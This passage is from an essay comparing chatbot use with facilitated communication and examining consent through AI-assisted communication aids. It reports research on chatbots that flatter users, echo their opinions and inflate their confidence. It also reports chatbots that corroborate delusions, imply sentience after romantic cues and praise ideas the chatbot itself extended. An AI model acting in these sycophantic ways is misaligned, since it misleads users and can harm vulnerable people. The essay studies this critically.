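Even an opinion that a person has made fully her own can be wrong, because her evidence for it may be poor. If the planner learns that the chatbot suggested blocked drains as the cause of the flooding, she doesn't have to give up the idea, but she should check the town's maintenance records. If they show that the worst floods happened where the drains were blocked, she will have the second source she thought she had.

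## Is a user more like the facilitator or the client?

When the planner put her name to the idea of "resilient infrastructure", she was in much the same position as a client in FC, because people credited her with something the other party had supplied. When she asked the chatbot whether blocked drains were flooding the streets and took its "yes" as a second opinion, she may have been more like a facilitator. Her question already contained the answer, and she credited it to the chatbot.

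A user can therefore resemble either of them, even within one conversation.

| | Facilitated communication | User as client | User as facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the knowledge? | The facilitator | The model | The user |
| Who acts? | The facilitator steers the client's hand | The model generates text and the user accepts it | The user writes a prompt and the model replies |
| Who gets the credit? | The client | The user | The model |
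| Who is mistaken? | The facilitator and anyone who believes her | The user, if she forgets the source, and her readers | The user |
| What would a blind test show? | Answers match what the facilitator saw | The text contains information that only the model had | The reply changes with the opinion the user states |

An experimenter would test whether the planner is like a client by giving her and the chatbot different information. Suppose only she knows that Mill Lane floods first, and only the chatbot has a report recommending a pumping station. If her memo recommends a pumping station, that idea came from the chatbot, just as the word "cup" came from the facilitator who had seen the cup.

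She could test whether she is like a facilitator by asking the chatbot about the flooding in three new conversations. In one she says she suspects the drains, in another the new car park, and in the third she just asks for the cause. If the chatbot agrees with whichever cause she names, its agreement isn't evidence for either. If it names the drains all three times, her opinion probably didn't produce the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. She should repeat each version a few times, because a model's answers vary.

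Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an everyday example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A chatbot will probably say yes to someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

### Taking credit for the model's words

Like the client in facilitated communication (FC), the user gets credit for words they didn't write. But the user is also mistaken about who wrote them, as the facilitator was in FC. The client may have known all along that the words weren't his. The user can make this mistake whether or not the model has any beliefs about authorship, so research on memory explains it better than anything known about FC clients.

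Still, a chatbot can give the user credit much as facilitators gave it to clients. The essay *Dead Cognitions* warned of this without testing it, but real conversations contain passages that fit the description. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Often the chatbot rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user how important it was. In one reply, the chatbot praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated". A user who reads this might later remember the extended version as her own. Moore and colleagues didn't test for this, though, and their participants were not typical users.

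People don't always accept credit for what they make with an AI. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded what people said while they built software with one. They usually described the activity as their own, using 131 phrases in which "I" did the creating and 69 in which the AI did. But when they talked about who had made the product, they credited the AI 130 times and themselves 66 times. The share of credit they gave themselves also fell from 38% to 28% during the session. So people can feel busy and in charge without claiming the result, at least while they are still working on it, though the study did not ask them again a week later.

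### Getting one's own opinion back

A user is like a facilitator only if her own views shape what the model tells her. Researchers have often measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which users stated a wrong answer, with phrases such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average, with rates for individual families from 47% to 95%. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed more with statements than with questions, and more still when the user wrote in the first person.

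A language model processes text in a series of layers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's opinion enters the processing several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases what it retrieves. So the model's agreement with the user doesn't seem to be just politeness added to an answer it has already reached.

Batista and Griffiths tested what such agreement does to people by asking 557 of them to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people stated their best guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another set. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which follows the real rule but disproves the guess.

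| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident but rarely found the rule. They did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random examples found the rule five times as often but became much less confident.

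The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery, where the difference between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. But about 16% of people who saw random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. A number puzzle also carries low stakes, so people might react differently when the chatbot agrees with them about politics or their marriage.

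Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that agreement can mislead someone who reasons correctly. Suppose the planner and many other people think blocked drains and the car park are equally likely to be causing the floods, and each asks a chatbot for one piece of evidence. If the drains are to blame, 80% of the available evidence points to them, and if the car park is to blame, only 20% does. One piece of evidence pointing to the drains should therefore raise a person's belief that the drains are the cause from 50% to 80%, and one pointing to the car park should lower it to 20%.

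Now suppose the drains really are to blame. If the chatbot picks evidence without regard to what people think, their average belief in the right explanation rises to

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

But suppose half the people say they suspect the drains, half say they suspect the car park, and the chatbot picks evidence as if each person's guess were true. Evidence for the drains then turns up only half the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), and the average belief is

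0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

As a group they have learned nothing, but each is now 80% sure of one explanation or the other. If they keep asking, they will tend to become surer of their first guess.

The planner counted the chatbot's opinion twice because she had forgotten where it came from. In this example, people could remember every message and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they don't know that their own guesses determined the evidence.

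### Do users notice the echo?

People seem to be poor at telling agreement from independent judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they were wrong.

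Participants often called the chatbot that endorsed them "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had endorsed or disapproved of them. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found, in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, that participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased.

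In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more affected by its endorsement. This is only an association, because the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not vary it. People who liked being told they were right may have called the adviser objective for that reason.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more agreeable than the other, and reported no significant difference in how helpful or reliable the two were. Yet when asked, many could describe chatbots elsewhere that had contradicted themselves to agree with the user.

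Users also get few chances to discover the difference, because ordinary chatbots rarely lower their confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became less confident in 13.9% of their discussions with an AI set to be objective, but in only 3.6% of those with the baseline version. They also rated the objective AI as less respectful.

These experiments show that a user's stated opinion can change a model's answer, that the model's agreement can make people more confident, and that many people mistake this agreement for impartial advice. This is a mild form of the facilitator's error. Participants thought they had received an outside opinion, but most had no reason to think they were in contact with a hidden person.

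### Messages from another mind

All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study wrote messages that treated the chatbot as sentient. One asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then revised the message and pasted it into conversation after conversation. The chatbot then described the result as "emergent behavior". The user had found a personality that came from the pasted text, much as a facilitator might find in a client the character she had given him. But the user wasn't the text's only author, since the chatbot had written the first version.

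Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. We would expect this if chatbots return what users put in, but it could also happen because the conversation was already romantic. The study also can't show how common such beliefs are, because people volunteered their conversations and the researchers left out those with no sign of delusion.

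*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, her brother had been a software engineer, and she became convinced that he had left a digital version of himself for her to unlock. The chatbot told her, "The door didn't lock." Much of the delusion's content came from her grief and her knowledge of her brother. But Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that she hadn't believed she could reach him until a night of heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot wasn't simply repeating a belief she already held. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which could have contributed to her psychosis.

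*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", and it answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". He had come to trust the chatbot as a source, and its replies seemed to give his ideas outside confirmation. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

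After recovering, the man gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This was a kind of informal blind test, but it varied the model and kept the prompt the same. The different answer suggests that the first model had contributed something to its reply beyond what was in his prompt. To find out how much he had contributed, he would have had to keep the model and change the prompt.

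*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She chose the subject, but on this account the chatbot supplied the claim about her. She also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, so the case can't show that the chatbot made her ill.

A second mathematical model, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), supports the idea that agreement alone could make a rational person certain of something false. The paper notes that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of people who developed outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. The model shows how agreement could produce such beliefs, but it doesn't establish that this happened in those cases.

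### Chatbots, automatic writing and Ouija boards

In Griffith Review's *Ghostwriting in the machine*, Tenille McDermott compares chatbots with automatic writing, in which a person writes without feeling that they are composing the words. The poet W. B. Yeats and his wife, Georgie Hyde-Lees, practised it for years. He asked questions, and she wrote down answers that both attributed to spirits they called "communicators". The couple already belonged to an occult society, and McDermott argues that the messages expressed beliefs they already had. She thinks chatbots do the same, and calls their output "ourselves, refracted".

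The comparison fits a chatbot that echoes its user. Like the planner, Yeats asked a question and took the answer to come from elsewhere, although much of it had probably come from his own side of the conversation.

But a chatbot can also tell people things they never knew. It can give the planner the date of a flood she has never heard of, which she can then check in the town's records, whereas two Ouija players who hadn't heard of the flood could spell out its date only by luck. If she passes off that information as her own, she is like the client again. McDermott's claim that chatbots don't challenge their users is also too strong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models accounts of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, but not in the other 49%. Even the chatbot in Shah and Morrin's report advised the patient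 to get some sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

The user often supplies the conclusion, and the model supplies new facts to support it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, chatbots made people's political views more extreme mainly by giving them one-sided facts. The person contributed only the choice of side, and the facts may all have been true and new to her.

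Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are uncanny* suggests the Ouija planchette as a metaphor for language models, and Dunne (2025), in *AI and the Mysterious*, discusses how these models are like and unlike tools of divination. The planchette metaphor fits better if we imagine many players, including everyone whose writing helped train the model. The user also has a finger on the planchette and can often move it, but most of what it spells comes from other people.

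### Where the comparison with FC fails

Facilitators and Ouija players fail to notice their own contribution partly because they share a movement with someone else. The psychologist Chris French, who used to play with friends and an upturned wineglass, told Discover's *What's The Spooky Science Behind The Ouija Board?* that the illusion of the glass moving by itself was "incredibly strong". A chatbot user shares no movement with the model and knows which words she typed. But she may overlook how her wording affected the reply, because "Are the drains blocked?" and "I'm sure it's the drains" feel like the same question to someone who suspects the drains.

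A chat also leaves a visible record, so the planner can scroll up and see that she mentioned the drains first. Moore and colleagues could study their 19 cases only because such records existed. The record shows who introduced an idea in that conversation, but not why the model agreed with it. To check whether her opinion influenced the model, the planner can ask again in a new conversation and leave her opinion out. A facilitator can't do the same with a client, because the client remembers the last session.

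The user can also read the model's words and delete any she dislikes before submitting them. The words attributed to an FC client may have been someone else's, and a client who disagreed with them usually had no accepted way to say so except through the same facilitator. This difference is the greatest weakness in comparing a user with a client. However, being able to reject words gives the user little protection when the model echoes her beliefs, because she has no reason to reject what she already believes.

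Finally, users know that a model generates text, while facilitators believed they weren't writing. This knowledge should prevent some mistakes about who composed a paragraph, at least on the day they write it, but it seems to do less to keep people from being swayed by replies that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement affected their judgment just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for warnings about the chatbot.

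### Does calling AI a tool lead people to claim too much?

In the finger-reading experiments, students who had seen a film supporting FC gave their partner more credit for answers they had produced themselves. The reverse might happen with AI. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool, like a spell-checker, may not consider it a possible source of ideas. If she can think of nobody else who could have supplied an idea, she may conclude that it was hers.

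This hypothesis is untested. No published study seems to have changed how people think of an AI and then measured whether they claimed more of its ideas than they should.

The closest study is *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, in which 18 writers used the same AI, presented to each as a chat partner called Wordsworth, a tool with menus and sliders, or a magic quill. The sliders did nothing, but several writers who had them felt more in control. Writers who used Wordsworth talked more about who contributed ideas, and one said that "some ideas definitely come from the AI". This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. But the study relied on interviews with about six people per version, and it did not compare their impressions with a record of who contributed what. And one writer who used the tool version said he could claim no ownership of the text because it was so unlike his own style.

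*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers indirect support. Participants judged a story in which one party told another to hack bank accounts. When the AI had little agency, they held the human more responsible, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. When the AI had more agency, they held whoever did the hacking more responsible. So people may overlook the part played by something they see as a tool. But the participants were blaming a stranger for a crime, which is very different from taking credit for an idea.

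Someone who calls AI "just a tool", as one of the postcard writers did, may still remember what it contributed. A test of memory would therefore have to ask who first suggested each idea, because people's answers about who the author is also depend on what they think deserves credit.

Researchers could give everyone the same assistant, describe it to half of them as a tool and to the other half as a collaborator, and record whether each idea came from the person or the assistant. A week later, they would ask participants to recall the source of each idea. If the hypothesis is right, people who heard "tool" should claim more of the assistant's ideas as their own, even if both groups used the same number of its ideas. They should also be less likely to attribute their own ideas to the assistant. If they were only more likely to leave the assistant's name off the finished text, the description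 would have changed their view of authorship but not their memory.

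## When do assisted words count as consent?

If someone misremembers who wrote a memo, the wrong person may get the credit, or a weak idea may get too much trust. The same mistake can do far more harm when the words are taken as consent to decisions about a person's body, money or home.

Suppose a doctor asks a man whether he agrees to an operation. His consent is informed only if the doctor has told him what the operation involves and what the alternatives are, and he understands this well enough to weigh it. His consent must also be voluntary, meaning that nobody has forced or pressured him, and he has to express the decision himself, in speech, in writing or with a nod.

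When authorship is in doubt, we can't tell whether the last of these requirements is met. If a helper unknowingly produced the "yes", the man hasn't agreed, even if he understood everything and would have said yes. Evidence for the other requirements is usually lost too. Doctors judge whether patients understand largely from their replies, and often learn about pressure only when a patient mentions it. If someone else may be writing the replies, the doctor can't rely on them for either purpose, even though the man may understand perfectly well.

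### Anna Stubblefield and D.J.

The best-known case of supposed consent through FC involves Anna Stubblefield, a professor and department chair at Rutgers University. This account follows the New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (2017). In 2009, one of her students asked whether FC might help his younger brother, whom the court calls D.J. D.J., then 29, had cerebral palsy, could not speak, and needed help with every part of daily life. A court had already found him legally incapacitated and made his mother and brother his guardians.

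Stubblefield had studied FC for three days at Syracuse University and knew about the research against it. After working with D.J., she became convinced that he had been misdiagnosed as having the intellect of a young child. In May 2011 she told his mother and brother that she and D.J. had had sex and were in love. D.J. appeared to confirm this by typing while Stubblefield supported him.

D.J.'s brother then tried a simple blind test. While Stubblefield facilitated, he asked D.J. about family matters she supposedly didn't know. To "Who is Georgia?", the pair typed that Georgia had "in high school worked for mom". To "Who is Sally?", they typed "Georgia in our family circle is mom's little nephew's ki", and stopped. The brother said both answers were wrong, because Georgia was his aunt's sister and Sally was another name for her. Stubblefield said both were right, because Georgia was "kin"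 and had looked after D.J. when he was of high school age.

The best evidence for her view is that the second answer connected Sally with Georgia. But Stubblefield had heard Georgia's name in the previous question. Two questions are also too few, and the answers were vague enough for each side to interpret them its own way. A better test would have used many questions with short answers that the family had written down beforehand.

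In 2015 a jury convicted Stubblefield of two counts of aggravated sexual assault, and the judge sentenced her to two concurrent 12-year prison terms. She had never denied the sexual activity, and prosecutors knew about it only because she had told people. Her defence was that D.J. was able to consent. Her openness suggests that she believed this, although the judge called her a "predator" at sentencing. Her belief was relevant to her guilt, but it didn't establish that D.J. had agreed. She was also especially unsuited to help him answer, because she wanted him to say yes.

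The appeal court overturned the conviction in June 2017 because the trial judge had kept the jury from hearing about an assessment by Rosemary Crossley, the Australian founder of FC. Crossley had spent twelve hours with D.J. and reported that he got 43 of 45 scored questions right by choosing buttons, letters, words or pictures without physical support. The appeal judges thought the jury should have decided what this was worth, and added that they weren't giving their own view of the evidence. Their decision did not rest on accepting FC, and Stubblefield didn't contest the ruling that it was too unreliable to use as scientific evidence.

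Luck can't explain 43 correct answers, because even with only two choices per question, someone guessing would do that well about three times in 100 billion attempts. D.J. may have known the answers, Crossley may have influenced him, or she may have counted accidental movements as answers. A stand for the answering devices would have removed much of the doubt, but Crossley had none of the right height, so she held them herself, steadily by her account. The trial judge watched the video and thought that she held a device near D.J.'s favoured hand and pulled it away once he hit it. The judge said that if she had left it there, he might have hit "no" too.

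Instead of facing a second trial, Stubblefield pleaded guilty in March 2018 to the lesser charge of aggravated criminal sexual contact. She admitted that she should have known D.J. was legally unable to consent, according to the Associated Press' *Professor accused of assaulting disabled man pleads guilty*. She had already spent nearly two years in prison, and the judge sentenced her to time served. The Associated Press' *Professor who assaulted disabled man gets time served* reports that D.J.'s family had also won a $4 million civil judgment against her.

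### An accusation nobody checked

FC has also produced accusations that the disabled person may never have made. In November 2007, a severely autistic girl at a Michigan high school appeared to type, with an aide facilitating, that her father had sexually abused her. *Wendrow v. Michigan Department of Human Services* (2013), a decision of the United States Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes what followed. The court had to accept the family's version of disputed facts at that stage of their lawsuit, so some details of how officials behaved are less certain than others.

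The family and Sandra McClennan, an FC supporter who had trained the girl's helpers, asked investigators to use a facilitator who hadn't heard the allegations or couldn't hear the questions. Investigators instead used the same two school employees throughout. In the main interview, the typed answers included misspellings of the names of the girl's father and brother, relatives who didn't exist, and a claim that she had typed a message about the abuse to her mother at the age of six, years before she began using FC. Prosecutors charged the father anyway, and he spent 80 days in jail.

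At a hearing, the judge had someone ask the girl simple questions while her facilitators were out of the room. The facilitators then came back and helped her type. She produced mostly gibberish and answered none of the questions correctly. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2008, and the girl and her brother returned home after more than three months. The family later received $1.8 million from the local police department, according to Reason's *Justice Denied* (2011).

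The accusation harmed the girl as well as her father. A social worker took her for a gynaecological examination without permission from her parents, her court-appointed guardian or a judge. Officials were trying to protect her by acting on what they took to be her words, but they put her through an examination she may not have wanted.

There were many other such cases. Viadero (1993), in *Facilitated Communication Under New Scrutiny*, reported that a New York court had dismissed charges against a father whose daughter had supposedly typed that he had raped her more than 200 times. *False Allegations of Abuse*, a page on a website that opposes FC, counts at least 60 cases by the mid-1990s. After a failed authorship test, investigators can't treat the typed message as the child's testimony. They should still follow up any other evidence, because the failed test doesn't show that no abuse took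 place.

### Aids that can answer without the user

Some people who can't rely on speech use a communication aid, a device that speaks or displays what they select or type. Manufacturers are starting to build language models into these aids. Griffiths and colleagues ask whether this could repeat the history of facilitated communication. They use casuistry, a method in ethics that compares a new case with an older one that people have already judged.

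Their clearest example is an aid that hears a conversation partner and replies without any input from its user. They simulated this with ChatGPT. The partner complained about the rain and mentioned plans to go out on Friday, and the program answered that the plans sounded exciting. When the partner described a pub crawl with a quiz, it called this a perfect mix of fun and challenge.

The replies are friendly, but they would be equally plausible from any other user. The program has also more or less accepted an invitation. Its user might hate pubs or be busy on Friday, and the partner would have no reason to suspect either.

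Adding personal details doesn't necessarily help. In a second example, Griffiths and colleagues gave ChatGPT a short profile of someone from Mansfield who liked Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it generated small talk based on those details. If a relative or therapist had written the profile, the aid's words would reflect that person's idea of the user. An FC facilitator does much the same when she types what she thinks her client would say.

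Griffiths and colleagues distinguish between a user who understands a message and chooses it or helps to build it, and a system that produces messages the user doesn't understand. They don't claim that every aid with a language model would become "techno-FC". One could test for this difference by keeping the conversation the same and changing what the user wants to say. If the replies stay the same, the user isn't their author.

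### Why people want faster aids

Communication aids should not exclude language models, because a slow aid can also keep people from saying what they want. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) cites typical rates of 12 to 18 words a minute for people who use aids, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. Some users manage only about two words a minute. By the time they have finished a joke or an objection, the conversation has often moved on.

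Composing a message can also be exhausting for people who select letters with their eyes or by pressing a single switch several times for each choice. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes a system that offers full phrases when people enter shortened text. In the study, people who typed with their eyes wrote faster and needed fewer keystrokes when they used the system.

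People who use communication aids don't all want the same balance between speed and control. Weinberg and colleagues had five users try four ways of making quick, funny remarks. When timing mattered, the participants were willing to give up some control over the wording. In other research, users had been reluctant to do this, and some worry that people will think them lazy or inauthentic. Someone might reasonably let an aid finish a joke but want to choose every word of a reply to a doctor.

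Requiring users to produce every word alone would also be unfair, since nobody else communicates that way. Griffiths and colleagues describe a child who used an aid to say "nervous", "me" and "Mom" about a photograph, while a therapist drew out the story with questions. Preece, Sullivan and colleagues went further in *Making my voice and owning its future*. Preece, the first author, uses a communication aid and doesn't read. The team combined sentences Preece had already composed with remarks from their discussions, read short passages aloud together, and rewrote them until Preece was satisfied.

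Preece's co-authors clearly influenced the wording, but Preece had contributed sentences of their own and, unlike most FC clients, could reject the result.

### Three months with a personal model

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes living with such an aid in unusual detail. The lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has typed to communicate for more than a decade. He saved nearly 20,000 of his own messages over seven months, and the team trained a version of GPT-4.1 mini on them. He then used the model for three months. It suggested continuations of his sentences, and he could accept a suggestion up to any word.

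He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.9 out of 5. While rushing through an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. The model plainly wasn't writing his messages for him, but its suggestions still had some influence on what he said. Once, while he was describing a study, the app suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say that, but he accepted it because it was accurate.

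That was a reasonable decision, because he read the words, understood them and agreed. Over time, though, he noticed the model steering conversations towards familiar patterns. Some of his conversation partners read suggestions on his screen and took them for his words before he had accepted them, and a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

Weinberg types quickly and helped design the system, so other users may find it harder to resist suggestions. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an aid could offer longer predictions as its user gets tired, since tired users may accept them more readily. This could save users a great deal of effort in ordinary conversation, but it would be dangerous for consent, because the aid would write more of the answer just when the user was least able to check it.

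### Words decoded from the brain

Speech neuroprostheses turn the brain signals of a person trying to speak into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He used one of these devices at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute with it, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

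The system first estimates which speech sounds he is attempting. Language models then select the most likely sentence, so they always have some influence on the words. The researchers checked accuracy by asking him to say sentences shown on a screen, and the most accurate version of the system got over 99% of the words right. This resembles a blind authorship test, because the researchers knew the intended sentence but the decoder had only his brain signals and its language models. It could hardly have produced so many correct sentences without him.

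He did less well in everyday conversation, where nobody else knew what he meant to say. After each sentence he could correct the text and rate it. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53% as correct straight away, corrected 13%, and left 26% as mostly correct; the rest were wrong. Errors often looked like ordinary English, so a listener couldn't have relied on clumsy wording to spot them. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct.

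An invented example shows how a language model could reverse an answer. Suppose a patient's brain signals fit "I don't want the tube" twice as well as "I do want the tube", but the language model considers the second sentence five times as likely. If the system multiplies the two, the odds in favour of "don't" are

2 × 1/5 = 2/5,

and it displays "I do want the tube". Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but any system that prefers likely sentences will be least reliable when someone wants to say something unexpected.

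The amount a language model adds varies. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin system got 61.5% of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) report another possible source of error, which is that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain–computer interface. A system might therefore respond to the doctor's question before the patient has tried to answer.

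In other systems, the language model comes after the brain implant. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and controls a computer through a Neuralink implant, used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on social media, according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*. CIOTechOutlook's *Third Neuralink Patient Communicates Despite Being Nonverbal with ALS* describes an app that listens to conversations and gives him possible replies in a copy of his old voice. This resembles the aid that Griffiths and colleagues worried about, but Smith chooses what it says.

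### How to check a "yes"

Suppose a doctor asks a woman who types with her eyes whether she wants a feeding tube. Her communication aid picks up the question and offers four replies: yes, no, a request for more information, and a request for more time.

Choosing among options is quick and leaves the decision to her, as long as the list includes what she wants to say. The list should therefore always include a way to reject every option. The aid can shuffle the list and ask her to choose again. If there are four options and she always picks the top one, she has a one in four chance of giving the same answer the second time, and a one in sixteen chance of giving it both the second and third times. Consistent choices show that she is responding to the content, though she may still not understand it fully.

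The doctor can also check by asking, "You want the tube. Is that right?" This catches mistaken glances and decoding errors, which is why the correction screen was so useful to the man with ALS. The check is much weaker if she tends to say yes to everything, or if someone is holding the "yes" button near her hand.

Asking the question again in another form helps with the first of these problems. The doctor might ask, "Would you rather manage without a tube?" Someone who wants the tube should now say no. But this check fails if the aid writes the replies itself, because a language model can easily answer both questions consistently without any input from the user.

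For serious decisions, it is safest to turn off the suggestions and accept a slower answer. At two words a minute, a ten-word reply takes five minutes. That would be unbearable for a whole conversation but seems a reasonable wait when the subject is surgery, sex, or where someone will live. The woman could also spread a longer answer over several days, writing when she is rested. If she needs physical help to answer, the helper shouldn't know the question or have a stake in the answer.

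A disabled patient might object that nobody asks speaking patients to prove their answers are their own. This is a good reason not to test people every time they communicate. It is usually better to test the aid in advance, with harmless messages whose content only the user knows, and keep extra checks for decisions that are hard to reverse. Doctors also check speaking patients' understanding more carefully before surgery than before taking their blood pressure.

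Some people can't give a reliable answer without a helper or model that may be supplying the answer. They still have wishes, which they may show by turning towards something or pushing it away, and others should take these seriously. But relatives or guardians who decide for them should say so. In the Stubblefield case, facilitated communication made it look as though D.J. had decided for himself.

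### When a fluent answer proves too little

Even if the woman definitely chose her reply, it may not show that she understood the decision. Suppose the aid offers "I understand the risks and would like to go ahead". She only has to recognise this as the option that means yes to select it, and she may not even notice that it also claims she understands the risks. If she had composed the sentence alone, she would have had to think of the risks and decide to mention them.

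Patients who speak for themselves can also recite words they don't understand, but their own phrasing often reveals the misunderstanding. Someone who asks "so the tube comes out on Monday?" shows the doctor that she thinks it is temporary. A language model might turn the same rough input into a smooth sentence about accepting the treatment plan, and the doctor would no longer see what she had misunderstood.

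The doctor could ask her what would happen if she refused, or what would make her change her mind. These questions test her understanding only if she answers them without the aid's suggestions, since a language model can explain feeding tubes well. Even "food stops, get weak," written with the suggestions off, would be better evidence that she understands than a perfect paragraph written with them on.

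Griffiths and colleagues point out that a child who is still learning to communicate may not yet know what she thinks, especially about matters of opinion. If an aid offers her an adult-sounding view, she may adopt it before she has formed her own. Her choice from the list would be sincere, but adults could easily mistake it for a settled wish.

### Agreeing to be influenced

People who can speak and type easily also agree to things without understanding them, such as when they click "I agree" without reading the terms. Someone who turns on a writing assistant has agreed to receive suggestions, but it is less clear that she has agreed to let them change her opinions.

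Writers in the experiments with one-sided assistants couldn't have agreed to this influence, because the researchers hid the instruction to favour one side. Ordinary writing tools often warn users that AI can make mistakes, but this does little to alert them to influence, since every suggestion could be true and still support the same side.

People can consent to influence they don't notice. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't notice her operation, but she agreed to it beforehand. A writer could likewise agree to use an assistant whose suggestions favour one side, perhaps for a debating speech. She would need to know which side it favours, who chose that side, and that suggestions may affect her even if she rejects them. She would also need to be able to turn the assistant off without losing the rest of the program.

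Telling people may not be enough, though, since warning writers about the biased assistant made no difference. A writer can believe such a warning, and so have the information that consent requires, but wrongly think it applies only to other people. Even Weinberg, who knew far more about his model than any ordinary user could, noticed its steering only gradually.

Companies can't disclose every bias in an assistant, because some come from the model's training and may still be unknown. They can say that they haven't tested for bias on a subject, which is more useful than calling the assistant neutral. They have no such excuse for staying silent if someone has deliberately told the assistant to favour a product, a party or an opinion.

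The more serious the document, the more a writer needs to know about the assistant and the more reason she has to work without it for a while. Requiring a consent form for every suggested word would be absurd, since a suggested greeting in an email does no harm, and newspapers and friends also influence people without their consent. But a newspaper's readers can usually find out which side it is on, and its sentences don't appear in the middle of their own.

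Suppose the town planner drafts instructions for her medical care in case she later can't speak for herself. She types "If I am unlikely to recover, I would", and the assistant adds "not want machines to keep me alive". It sounds sensible, so she accepts it. Years later, doctors read the sentence when she can no longer explain or correct it.

The sentence could still be a valid expression of her wishes, just as a will drafted by a lawyer is valid. But she may have had no settled view until the assistant offered one. She could reduce that risk by writing down what she wants before she turns on the assistant, then using the assistant only to tidy the wording. She could then ask her doctor to describe a few situations, such as a coma from which one patient in ten recovers, and say what she would want in each. If her answers don't match the document, she can still change it.

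## Who answers for AI-assisted text, and how can contributions be checked?

Doctors reading the planner's medical instructions would need to know what she wanted, but readers of her flood memo mostly need to know whether it is right and who will answer for it if it isn't. She can answer for the memo even if the chatbot supplied half its ideas, because vouching for a text is separate from originating it. Vouching for a text means telling readers they can rely on it and accepting the consequences if they can't.

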